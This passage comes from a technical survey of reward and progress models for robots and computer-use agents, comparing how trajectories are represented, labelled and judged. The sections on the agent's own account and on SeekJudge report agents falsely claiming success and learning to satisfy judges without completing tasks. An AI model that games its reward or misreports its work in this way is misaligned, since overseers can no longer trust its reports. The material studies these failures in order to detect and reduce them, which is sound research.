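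*RoboReward* chose its five-point scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. Agents learned about equally fast from five levels of progress and from a continuous score, and more slowly from a learned yes-or-no judgement. People also find the five-point scale easier to apply consistently. On the benchmark, which shares no task descriptions with the training data, RoboReward-8B had an average error of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the same VLM before fine-tuning and 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025. On a real robot, RoboReward-8B's rewards raised success from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. Rewards from a person raised success to 75% and 90%.

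*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses less of the trajectory. Its progress model can't take into account whether the arm crossed the pan on the way to the spoon. The model was trained on frames from 24 datasets, labelled only by their position in the recording. Fine-tuning reduced its average error on such labels from 0.38 to 0.30. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames were, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of only 0.27. The order of the model's scores was more reliable than their values. On attempts in a simulator, it put 80% of pairs of observations in the right order.

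Their main test started from a policy that already succeeded in 55.6% of attempts at held-out tasks in the ManiSkill3 simulator. Further training changed this as follows:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Each row comes from a single trained policy, so the 1.5-point lead over Robometer could easily be chance. The order of the last three rows is more informative because it matches what Liang and colleagues found with different robots and tasks.

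Wu and colleagues also used their progress scores to select which of 60 recorded attempts a real robot should imitate. The success rate rose on all four tasks, for example from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer. With scores from the same VLM before fine-tuning, the success rate for opening the drawer fell to 18%, but the rate for pulling a tissue from its box reached 95%, compared with 88% with the fine-tuned model. In this experiment, fine-tuning made results more consistent across tasks.

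Robo-Dopamine and VLAC predict changes in progress instead of its level. A change is often easier to judge, because the model can compare two images directly. Adding up the changes gives the level, but the errors add up too. If each prediction has an independent error of about 0.05, the total after 100 steps is off by about 0.5. According to Liang and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine needs fine-tuning on one demonstration of each new task, while VLAC is part of a model that also outputs robot actions.

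Robo-Dopamine and VLAC probably both scored lower in Liang and colleagues' table than they would under their intended conditions. Robo-Dopamine was not given an image of the goal. VLAC's output should stay constant while a robot advances steadily, so its low VOC may partly reflect how the researchers converted changes into scores.

Schroeder and colleagues gave SOLE-R1 the hardest test. Each robot started with random actions and had no demonstrations or success signal, only the model's scores. The robots learned to succeed at least half the time on 24 of 40 unseen tasks. They reached that level on 7 tasks with scores from GPT-5 and on 5 with scores from Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND each had success rates near zero outside Meta-World, where they passed 40% on four tasks.

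Robometer's failure here is consistent with its success on the bowl task. The robot in that task started with a policy that worked one time in five, so Robometer mostly had to identify the good attempts. A robot that moves at random may not touch the object for a long time, and its only guidance comes from small differences between poor attempts.

SOLE-R1's written reasoning seems to help with those small differences. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version that gave only the number, its scores were flatter and noisier, and robots learned less. In most of the full model's failures, the scores were too low to guide the robot, while GPT-5 more often falsely reported success. SOLE-R1's input includes its previous estimate, which preserves some information from frames it no longer receives but can also carry early mistakes forward. The researchers sometimes left the estimate out during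 training to reduce the model's dependence on it.

Each of these teams ran its own comparison and found its own model to be the best. Wu and colleagues list five newer models from May to August 2026, including DenseReward, which creates artificial failures, and SARM2, which divides tasks into stages.

### Data, computing and delay

Preparing the data probably takes more effort than any other part of training a model like Robometer from scratch. RBM-1M takes up about 6 terabytes, even though Liang and colleagues kept at most 32 small frames per trajectory. Some sources also needed cleaning. One dataset had so many wrong labels and impossible tasks that an automatic filter removed 45% of its trajectories.

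Training took about two days on four Nvidia H200 processors. It ran for 6,500 steps of 64 pairs each, or 416,000 pairs. Those pairs could include at most 832,000 different trajectories, fewer than the dataset contains, so the model did not train on all of it.

A builder can instead start from Robometer, which is already trained. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 11,000 robot successes and failures by training a small set of added weights, which took 8 hours on a single processor. This raised tau from 0.44 to 0.79. The same procedure gave the original Qwen3-VL a tau of only 0.07, although its VOC was 0.70. For a builder with a few thousand recordings, the choice of starting model may therefore matter more than the details of fine-tuning.

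Robometer takes 0.6 to 1 second to produce a score. If the robot in the bowl experiment had waited that long at each of its 10,000 steps, the 40-minute session would have taken about two to three and a half hours. The researchers instead let the robot continue and added the rewards afterwards, which works because the learning algorithm trains on stored experience.

Wu and colleagues requested a score every ten steps and reused it in between. Requesting scores twice as often didn't consistently improve the results. Their progress model takes 0.36 seconds per response, but the version that writes a short comparison of two frames before choosing takes about 7 seconds. SOLE-R1 takes about 1 second per frame on an H100 processor, and it must score the frames in order because each estimate depends on the one before. GPT-5 took about 9 seconds per frame in the same test.

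## Turning the trajectory into text before scoring it

A written description can include details that nobody thought to measure, such as the spoon slipping. A feature program written by a language model computes the same quantities for every attempt, whereas a description, usually written by a VLM, can cover different details each time. Anyone can also read a description and compare it with the video, which they can't do with an embedding. If the scoring model reads only the text, then the text is the trajectory representation, and the model has no access to anything the text leaves out.

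### Describing the changes, then scoring the description

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, built a reward model of this kind, called ALVA. It queries a frozen VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments, in two stages:

1. A program arranges sampled frames in one large image and labels each frame with its time step. The VLM receives this image, the list of commands the agent executed and the instruction. It describes what changed from frame to frame.
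2. The VLM receives the description and the instruction, without any images. It returns a whole number from 0 (no relevant progress) to 3 (task complete).

Attempts last up to 50 steps, so the program splits them into ten-frame segments and joins the descriptions of the segments. If the second answer is not a single number from 0 to 3, the program discards it and the attempt gets no reward.

For the attempt that crosses the pan, a good description might be "In frames 3 to 5, the gripper passes over the pan. In frames 6 to 8, it closes on the spoon and lifts it off the hook." The second query can then lower the score because the gripper crossed the pan, even though the last frame doesn't show this.

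Kim and colleagues tested ALVA on 40 household tasks in a 3D simulator, ten each in a kitchen, a bathroom, a living room and a bedroom. Each task has two parts, such as picking up a mug and then turning on a lamp while holding it. They collected about 500 attempts per room from agents at different stages of training and counted a score of 3 as success. The table gives the results for different inputs to the first query. Precision is the share of attempts judged successful that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognized.

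| Input to the first query | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 45.3% | 92.3% | 35.5% |
| Frames with time labels | 48.3% | 97.3% | 38.3% |
| Frames and commands | 64.8% | 99.3% | 56.0% |
| Frames with time labels, and commands | 71.5% | 99.5% | 63.8% |

The commands help most. They include action names such as "Pickup" and "ToggleOn" but not the objects, so the VLM still has to tell from the images what the agent picked up. Asking the VLM to compare attempts instead of rating them worked much worse, with 88.8% precision and 27.5% recall.

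In every room, ALVA gave a 3 to fewer than 1% of failed attempts. But it missed more than a third of the successes, often giving them a 2 when the link between a command and the visible change was unclear.

Together, the columns imply that roughly 80% of the attempts were successful. A judge that always answered "success" would have been more accurate than ALVA, though its precision would have been only about 80%. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 5% of attempts succeed, as might happen early in training, a recall of 63.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.0095), or about 77%.

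### Training agents on the scores

The researchers then trained agents using the score from 0 to 3 as the reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows the highest task completion rate the agents reached during training.

| Reward | Kitchen | Bathroom | Living room | Bedroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own success signal | 79% | 87% | 70% | 65% | 75.3% |
| ALVA | 68% | 70% | 50% | 43% | 57.8% |
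| RoboCLIP | 26% | 36% | 30% | 25% | 29.3% |
| R3M | 11% | 34% | 32% | 18% | 23.8% |
| CLIP, last frame | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 3.0% |

ALVA's lead over the three similarity scores is large, but the experiment doesn't show that the written description caused it, because ALVA also uses a much more capable model than the others and receives the agent's commands. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with the obvious alternative of asking the same VLM to score the frames directly. They also changed the simulator so that objects in the agent's hand always stay visible, whereas in a real kitchen the gripper may hide the spoon. All the agents started with some human demonstrations in memory, so the results don't show whether ALVA can guide an agent that starts without them.

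The low false-positive rate applies only to the top score, but training uses all four levels. If an unfinished attempt and a successful one both score 2, the reward doesn't favor the successful one.

The first query takes about 25 seconds and the second takes 1.6 seconds, so ALVA is better suited to scoring finished attempts than to guiding a robot as it moves.

### Scenes as phrases and movements as numbers

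Earlier systems turned observations into text because their language models could not use images well or at all. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) worked with three environments in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*. Observations in a household game came from sentence templates that were filled in from the simulator's state, and a science game was already written in text. In the third environment, Touchdown, an agent follows directions through Google Street View images. The researchers collected noun phrases from the instructions, used CLIP to match each image patch to the most similar phrase, and inserted the phrases into a template that gives each thing's position relative to the agent.

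This method can leave out objects and describe things that aren't there. If no instruction mentions an object, the description cannot include it, and the matching rule still assigns the closest available phrase to the patch that shows it.

GPT-4 read the text in windows of 20 steps and listed the steps that helped with the task. A smaller language model learned to reproduce these judgements, and the agent then imitated its own helpful steps. After one round of this in unfamiliar environments, task completion rose from 62.6% to 74.6% in the household game, from 45.8% to 49.3% in the science game and from 57.5% to 62.8% in Touchdown.

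The smaller model's agreement with GPT-4, measured by F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), was 93.2 in the household game, 83.7 in the science game and only 43.9 in Touchdown. The Touchdown score may be low partly because the descriptions were crude, but the task is also different. These scores don't measure how often GPT-4 was right.

In *LAPP* (2025), Jian, Wei and colleagues gave a language model numerical logs instead of sentences. For a four-legged robot, each log recorded the commands, the robot's speed, height and tilt, and which feet touched the ground. The researchers chose logs because models such as GPT-4o had trouble with fine movements in video and were slow and expensive to use on it. The language model reads two logs and an instruction, such as to run with a bounding gait, and classifies the first attempt as better than the second, worse, equal or not comparable.

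A separate network learns a reward from these answers with the Bradley-Terry model. To allow for mistakes, Jian and colleagues assume that the language model answers at random 15% of the time. If P is the network's predicted probability of a preference, training uses

P′ = 0.85 P + 0.15 × 0.5.

P′ can't fall below 0.075, so a single wrong label adds at most −log 0.075 = 2.6 to the loss, however confident the network was. Without the correction, the loss has no upper limit, and a few bad labels could distort the reward. The correction doesn't help with consistent labeling mistakes, such as always misreading the sign of a tilt angle.

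The robot learned a backflip, which Jian and colleagues report could not be learned with earlier rewards designed by people or generated by language models. A backflip suits this representation because the robot's own state contains everything needed to judge it. In the spoon task, the log would also need the pan's position, so someone has to choose and measure the variables, as with hand-designed features. Reading movement from columns of numbers can also be hard for a language model, as the tests of ELEMENTAL suggested.

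### Web pages as text and as screenshots

When an agent uses a website or a computer, much of its trajectory is already text. The record usually contains the agent's actions, the reasoning it wrote before each one, and a screenshot of every page. It may also include each page's accessibility tree, which outlines the page's buttons, links and other elements in text for software such as screen readers.

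*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested which of these a judge needs. It contains 1,302 trajectories from four web agents, and experts labelled each one as a success or a failure. The judges in the table below are all language models or VLMs used without further training, and all except NNetNav's also receive the agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Judge | Form of the pages | Precision | Recall |
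|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Text of final page | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | Text of final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | Final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | Text of final page | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o with an earlier prompt (AER) | Final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
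| GPT-4o with an earlier prompt (AER) | Caption of final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 with an earlier prompt (NNetNav) | Summary of changes between pages | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Page text gave higher recall than a screenshot for all four models tested with each. Precision didn't follow a clear pattern. GPT-4o mini had lower precision with both forms together than with the screenshot alone, and Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information was a distraction.

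Comparing the two AER judges is the cleanest test of replacing an image with a description, and their results are nearly identical. The caption could still have lost information. GPT-4o mini did almost as well with no image or description of the page, so the judges probably relied mostly on the actions and reasoning.

NNetNav's summary of changes is the most similar to ALVA's description, and its precision is the lowest in the table. This may be partly due to the threshold, since NNetNav's judge gives a rating from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 as success, while ALVA's tests counted only the top score.

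The best form also depends on the question the model is asked. GPT-4o mini detected 59.1% of the cases where an agent was repeating itself without making progress when given only the actions and reasoning, but only 16.8% when also given the page text and screenshot.

### The agent's own account

The agent being judged writes the reasoning in these logs, and its account can be wrong. In one case from AgentRewardBench, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed.

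*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges depend on this text. It tested 27 VLMs on 1,019 human-labeled trajectories from websites, phones and desktop computers. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the actions and reasoning. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, recognized 91.1% of the successes and 88.9% of the failures, for a precision of about 86%. GPT-4o recognized 96.8% of the successes but only 69.0% of the failures, for a precision of about 70%.

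For twelve of the judges, the researchers then varied the input:

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove actions and reasoning | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove reasoning only | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Use fewer or different screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6–9% of the verdicts, so the effect of the screenshots is no larger than chance variation. But all the variants kept at least one screenshot, so the test doesn't show that judges can do without images. The text mattered most on the web, where what the agent typed may not be visible in the last few screenshots. Similarly, the judge for phone agents in *GSAR* (2026) did noticeably worse without the action history, partly because some tasks depend on steps that the final screen doesn't show.

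In OSReward, two thirds of the judges' errors came from accepting an unfinished task. In one example, the agent reported success although a required command never appeared in the terminal. An agent trained on such a judge can earn reward by writing a convincing final statement. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text when judges label data. When an agent is trained on the judge's scores, removing the reasoning and keeping the actions may be safer, since this lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points on average.

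Fine-tuning can also make a judge less likely to mistake failures for successes. After training on about 100,000 judgements, then further training on false claims of success, a 9-billion-parameter model caught 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%. However, the share of successes it recognized fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

### Errors that the second step cannot catch

In ALVA, the second query doesn't include the images. If the description says the agent put the egg in the fridge when the agent left it on the counter, the second query can detect the error only if another sentence contradicts it. Such errors are more likely in long trajectories. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of being described wrongly, about 40% of trajectory descriptions will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A mistake at the decisive step will affect the score, though most mistakes won't.

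The wording of the first query affects which errors occur. ALVA includes the instruction, which helps the VLM mention relevant details but also reveals the intended outcome. This can mislead the VLM, as it misled GPT-5.3 about the shirt. Without the instruction, the VLM might describe the arm's speed and leave out the pan. Kim and colleagues did not test how much the scores change with different wordings or repeated queries.

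Text taken directly from a page can be incomplete too. *AJ-Bench* (2026) warns its judge in the prompt that a long accessibility tree may be cut off, and instructs it to look for the missing information instead of guessing. The judge can interact with the website or computer after the agent has finished.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge return to the screenshots. One model fills four roles. For every step, the first role describes what changed between the screenshots before and after the action, and the second names the button or field that the agent clicked. Their outputs form a text timeline based on the screen and the actions instead of the agent's claims. The third role reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, picks one screenshot and asks a question about it. The fourth answers from that screenshot alone. This can repeat for up to eight rounds before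 the third role gives its verdict.

The researchers removed parts of the system and tested it on 278 difficult trajectories:

| Input to the verdict | F1, success of the attempt | F1, finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full timeline and questions about screenshots | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Full timeline only | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Timeline without descriptions of changes | 67.1 | 34.3 |

The text alone was nearly enough to judge the whole attempt. Returning to the screenshots helped more with finding the steps where the agent went wrong, which suggests the timeline often leaves out details of individual mistakes.

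Giving a judge all the screenshots at once can also lower its precision. Wan and colleagues took 123 cases in which one screenshot was enough to settle the verdict and always included that screenshot. Adding more screenshots from the same trajectory lowered a small VLM judge's precision from 56% to 45%, while adding meaningless images did not cause a similar drop.

A 9-billion-parameter version of SeekJudge had 68.6% precision and 80.8% recall on the 278 trajectories. CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots together, had 78.6% precision and 60.7% recall with GPT-5 mini. SeekJudge found more successes but also accepted more failures. Even so, in tests with two agents and three kinds of computer task, agents trained with SeekJudge's scores as the reward succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks (standard error 1.15) than agents trained with the benchmark's own rules.

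For one of the two agents, the researchers also compared the success rates given by the reward model and by the benchmark's rules during training. With CUAJudge, the judge's rate rose 25.0 points more than the rule-based rate, a sign that the agent was learning to satisfy the judge without doing the task. With SeekJudge, the difference was 4.2 points. SeekJudge's graded scores may account for some of its advantage, since CUAJudge gave only a yes or no.

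A judge can also describe a screenshot accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) includes a prompt that makes a VLM caption each screenshot before judging the attempt. Among 53 wrong judgements that the team analysed across its experiments, 35.8% came from faulty reasoning and 30.2% from misreading the images. Accepting a verdict only when several judges with different prompts agreed raised precision to 89.8%.

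### What a person can check

When ALVA gives a wrong score, a builder can usually tell which query failed by checking the description against the video. If they don't match, the first query failed. Otherwise the second did, since the description is all it receives about the attempt. SOLE-R1's written reasoning is less conclusive, because its score can also depend directly on the frames.

A builder can also test whether the score depends on the pan by changing "passes over the pan" to "passes beside the pan" in the text and repeating the second query, which takes less than two seconds. Searching a few hundred descriptions shows how often they mention the pan. If they rarely do, the builder needs to add a question about it to the first prompt before training starts.

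Training a feedback model to explain its judgements need not make them much worse. Zhong and colleagues trained a second version of their model to explain why each step was helpful, for example because the agent had found the candle it needed. This version's agreement with GPT-4 was less than 1.5 points below the original's in all three environments.

A reader who has only the text cannot tell when it describes an event that never happened, so some descriptions need to be checked against the recording. Checking is slow and not always conclusive. In OSReward, three annotators who had every screenshot, action and line of reasoning disagreed on 25% of the trajectories. Labelling and reviewing the collection took about 800 hours.

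## Choosing how much of the history the model sees

The builder must decide which moments of the attempt the representation covers. Suppose the instruction is "put two cups on the shelf". The cups are identical and come out of a dispenser one at a time, and the camera shows the dispenser but not the shelf, so the first and second picks look exactly alike. If each pick takes 20% of the attempt and each trip to the shelf and back takes 30%, true progress is 0.1 in the middle of the first pick and 0.6 in the middle of the second.

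| Input | Instructions it suits | Reward during the attempt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | The result stays visible ("open the drawer") | Yes | One image per score |
| Before-and-after pair | Each step makes a visible change | Yes | Errors add up over many pairs |
| Short window | The last few seconds settle it ("pour slowly") | Yes | A few images per score |
| Frames sampled from the whole prefix | A few long steps | Yes, if the model is fast enough | The gaps grow as the attempt goes on |
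| Complete trajectory | Any, if the camera recorded the relevant events | No | Computation grows with length |
| Recurrent memory | Counts, order and earlier events matter | Yes | Training has to teach the model what to keep |

### From one frame to the complete recording

A model that receives only the current frame must give both picks the same score, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them. The two picks take up 40% of the attempt, so they add at least 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the average error, however large the network is. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) proves a similar lower bound on the average error over a whole task. The bound depends on how often look-alike frames occur.

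A single frame can also make an unfinished task look finished. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put an object in a drawer but closes the drawer while it is empty, so the final image looks like success. PixL2R did well with only the last frame because its tasks left visible results.

A before-and-after pair lets the model judge a change. VLAC, the model from *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), computes

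c = VLAC(oᵢ, oᵢ₊Δ; l),

where oᵢ and oᵢ₊Δ are two frames, l is the instruction and c is how far the second frame advances the task beyond the first. The score doesn't depend on where the recording began. In the cup task, each pick adds 0.2 and each trip adds 0.3, so a program that sums the changes gets 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The running total does the counting. But if the robot fetches a third cup, the pairs look the same as before and the total rises to 1.5.

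With an eight-second window, the second pick may be recognizable because the gripper has just come back empty from the shelf, which doesn't happen before the first pick. With three cups, the second and third picks both follow a return trip, so the window doesn't show which is which.

Sampling from the whole prefix can show the return trip however long ago it happened, but only if a sampled frame falls during it. After 24 seconds, an event that lasts one second has about a 30% chance of appearing among Robometer's eight frames, and after five minutes the chance drops to about 2%.

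Even a model that receives the earlier events may not use them. Zhang, Wu and their team chose 24 robot tasks in which progress depends on the past, such as pressing a button eight times. They tested five progress models, including Robometer, TOPReward and VLAC, on 120 recordings. The models' average errors ranged from 16 to 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the button task, one model gave nearly the same value for all eight presses.

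The researchers then replaced the full instruction with a description of the current step, and the errors fell by 77–82%, to between 3 and 7 points. They conclude that the models can judge a step once they know which one is under way. However, this test also gave the models the true progress at the start of each step. The recordings have 4.6 steps on average, so a step is worth about 22 points, and always guessing the middle of the current step would give an error of only about 5 points. When each model instead started from its own estimate for the end of the previous step, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%.

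The ProgressCompass system uses general-purpose VLMs to identify the current step and check when it is finished, and an unmodified Robometer to score progress within that step. This lowered Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 points. Processing a recording of about 600 frames took 115 seconds, or 40 seconds per recording when five recordings shared the same models.

The complete trajectory gives the most evidence, because later frames can resolve ambiguities in earlier ones. If the camera turns to the shelf at the end and shows only one cup, the model can lower the scores for the second trip. But these scores are available only after the trajectory ends, so they can't be used to stop a robot before it makes a mistake.

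More video doesn't always improve the estimates, though. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLM fine-tuned on all the video up to the present with one fine-tuned on short clips plus a written memory. After each clip, the second model updates a list of completed and remaining steps. In the cup task, the list might record that the first cup is on the shelf. On first-person videos of everyday activities, the full-video model became less accurate relative to the memory model as the videos got longer. Its response time also grew almost in proportion to video length, while the memory model's stayed constant. A written memory doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the memory model's average error was 2 points in a simulator but 19 on these real videos.

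### Labels from stages instead of elapsed time

Even with enough history, a model needs training labels for the progress made by each moment. Robometer labels frame t of a T-frame demonstration as t/T, which works only if all demonstrations move through the task at the same relative pace.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied T-shirt folding, where flattening the shirt can take a few movements or many, and found that a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. If two demonstrations label it 0.2 and 0.8, a model trained with squared error learns to predict 0.5.

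SARM (stage-aware reward modeling) uses stages to make the labels agree. People mark where each stage of a demonstration starts and ends, and a program computes ᾱₖ, the average share of the time that stage k takes. A frame at time t in stage k, which runs from sₖ to eₖ, gets the label

y = (ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁) + ᾱₖ (t − sₖ)/(eₖ − sₖ).

In the larger of the two datasets, grabbing the shirt took 5% of the time, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening 25%, folding 55% and putting it away 10%. A shirt that has just been flattened therefore always gets 0.35, and the midpoint of the folding stage gets 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

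Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, even if someone loses hold of the shirt twice while flattening it. SARM leaves out demonstrations with serious mistakes and, like ReWiND, learns about lost progress from rewound clips.

SARM has two parts, each a small transformer. The first estimates the stage, and the second uses that estimate to predict progress within the stage. Both receive the robot's joint positions, along with the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames one second apart, all encoded by a frozen CLIP. SARM can give reward during an attempt because it computes each score from past frames only.

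The SARM paper tested its model on 36 real folding attempts by a robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. SARM's scores put 35 in the right category, compared with 27 for ReWiND. When trained without rewound clips, SARM got 30 right, although its error on human demonstrations was slightly lower. In a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM got 30 of 36 right and ReWiND got 28.

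These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because SARM also has a separate stage estimator. Training the same network once with time labels and once with stage labels would be a cleaner test.

SARM's accuracy on the folding attempts also depended on the spacing between frames. It got 35 right with one second between frames, but only 27 with half a second and 28 with two seconds. Half-second spacing made the window too short, and two-second spacing could skip important moments. The researchers chose one second based on these comparisons, so the figure of 35 may be somewhat optimistic.

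SARM also used its scores to weight 200 hours of demonstrations, much as GVL had. Each entry is the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Demonstrations used | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only quick demonstrations helped with the flat shirt but not with the crumpled one. A recording's length doesn't reliably indicate how well the shirt was flattened or folded.

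Stage labels would give the two cup picks different targets, 0.1 and 0.6, but wouldn't provide the evidence SARM needs to predict those targets. Its input would still be only the first frame and the last eight seconds. SARM suits shirt folding because crumpled, flat and folded shirts look different.

### A memory that continues through mistakes

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines stage labels with a memory that covers the whole attempt. Its model, REMORA, starts from a pretrained robot policy and estimates progress while the robot works.

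For each camera, REMORA keeps eight vectors as its memory. When a new frame arrives, the old memory M and the image features produce a candidate memory C. A small network then computes a gate G, with values between 0 and 1, and the update is

new M = normalize((1 − G) × old M + G × C).

The program applies this update to each number in the memory separately. A gate near 0 keeps the old number, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate. The model then incorporates information from the updated memory into the current image features before estimating progress. In the cup task, the memory could retain the fact that the first cup has reached the shelf.

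Whether the model would remember the first cup depends on its training. REMORA's training doesn't send the error at one frame back to the updates made at earlier frames. If forgetting the cup causes a mistake 20 seconds later, training can't directly correct the update responsible. The model can still learn to keep details that are useful straight away, and some of these may also help later.

The researchers' dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of real robot work, about 15.7 hours in total. In 1,953 recordings a robot handles parcels, and in 1,203 it picks up medicine bottles, scans their codes and stores them. People marked the stages and the frames where something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 245 of the bottle recordings but only 18 of the parcel recordings. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset shows robots recovering from mistakes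 but never failing a task.

During a marked mistake, the progress label falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. Suppose a 30-second stage runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so the label rises by 0.01 per second. If a five-second mistake begins after 10 seconds, the label drops from 0.30 to 0.25. It then rises by 0.25/15, or about 0.017 per second, to reach 0.5 by the end of the stage. The size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. *Grana* (2026) instead resets progress within the current subtask after a failure but keeps the credit for finished subtasks. Under this rule, a robot that drops the second cup would go back to 0.5.

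### Choosing between two possible stages

Like Robometer, REMORA spreads its prediction over a range of progress levels, but it uses 201 levels instead of ten. In the middle of a pick, an uncertain model might put half of the probability at 0.1 and half at 0.6. Taking the average, as Robometer does, would give

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

In the cup task, 0.35 means the robot is halfway through the trip with the first cup, which is wrong under either possibility. The error also affects the reward. If the previous estimate was 0.5 because the first cup was on the shelf, the average makes starting on the second cup look like a loss of 0.15.

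A different problem with the median is that it can jump when the robot has hardly moved. If the probability at 0.1 falls from 55% to 45% between two frames, the median goes from 0.1 to 0.6.

REMORA finds the peaks of the distribution and chooses the one nearest its previous estimate. After an estimate of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The estimate can fall when the robot makes a mistake, because the peak moves down. Using the previous estimate reduces the error, since picking one of two equally likely peaks at random would have the same average error as answering 0.35 (0.25 in both cases). But relying on the previous estimate can also prolong an error. If the model wrongly starts the second pick at 0.1, it will stay near that value as long as the distribution has a peak there.

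The comparison includes REMORA, SARM trained on the same labels, and altered versions of REMORA. Error is the average distance between the prediction and the label on a scale from 0 to 100. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the predictions over time matches the order of the labels.

| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: rank correlation | Bottles: error | Bottles: rank correlation |
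|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, median instead of nearest peak | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |
| Four frames over 3 seconds, no memory | 1.14 | 0.997 | – | – |
| Four frames over 1 second, no memory | 1.20 | 0.996 | – | – |
| Four frames over 0.1 seconds, no memory | 1.49 | 0.986 | – | – |
| REMORA with its pretrained VLM also fine-tuned | 1.15 | 0.998 | – | – |

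REMORA has the lower error on both tasks, but on the bottles task the difference is small and SARM orders the moments better. REMORA's curves are much smoother, and its error in how the slope changes from frame to frame is about two thirds lower than SARM's on both tasks. SARM is also a much simpler model built on frozen CLIP features, so the comparison doesn't show how much REMORA's memory contributes.

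The versions without memory are a better test of that, and they suggest a modest benefit. Extending the window from 0.1 to 3 seconds lowered the error by 0.35 points, and replacing the window with memory lowered it by another 0.04 points. But the researchers ran this comparison only on parcels, where one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake. They didn't test whether memory matters more for the bottles, where 25 of the 120 recordings contain one.

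Choosing the nearest peak cut the error on bottles by 45% compared with the median, but the median was slightly better on parcels. Wang, Niu and their team think the rule helps mainly when mistakes make progress ambiguous.

### What the labels cost in generality

SARM and REMORA need people to define the stages of each task and mark them in hundreds or thousands of recordings. A model trained to score shirt folding can't score "put two cups on the shelf" without new labels and more training. Robometer can return a score for an instruction that wasn't in its training data, although the score may be wrong. The evidence for REMORA also comes from one type of robot.

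*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces task-specific stages with 21 types of action that recur across tasks, such as pulling or pouring. Its action recognizer trains on 66 hours of clips from 100 tasks, but its progress estimator still trains on the tasks it will score. On demonstrations of ten tasks, the mean squared error was 0.020 for SARM2, 0.036 for ReWiND and 0.093 for Robometer. Fine-tuning Robometer on the same ten tasks lowered its error to 0.043, so much of its disadvantage came from the lack of task-specific data.

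Shared action types lose some of what made stages useful, because both cup picks would presumably get the same label and the recent frames cover only about six seconds. SARM2 also returns to elapsed time as its target, predicting −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1. It reports that this target was easier to fine-tune on attempts of varying length. The error on the ten tasks therefore measures how well a model predicts the fraction of an attempt's duration that has elapsed.

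A recurrent memory can work across tasks. Chen, Cao and their team trained RoboLongR's reward model on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and on recordings of real robots from Open X-Embodiment, then used it to train robots on 18 other tasks. To make the order of events matter, they cut demonstrations into segments and swapped two of them, so that the robot might close a drawer before putting anything in it. The training target is 0 from the first misplaced segment on.

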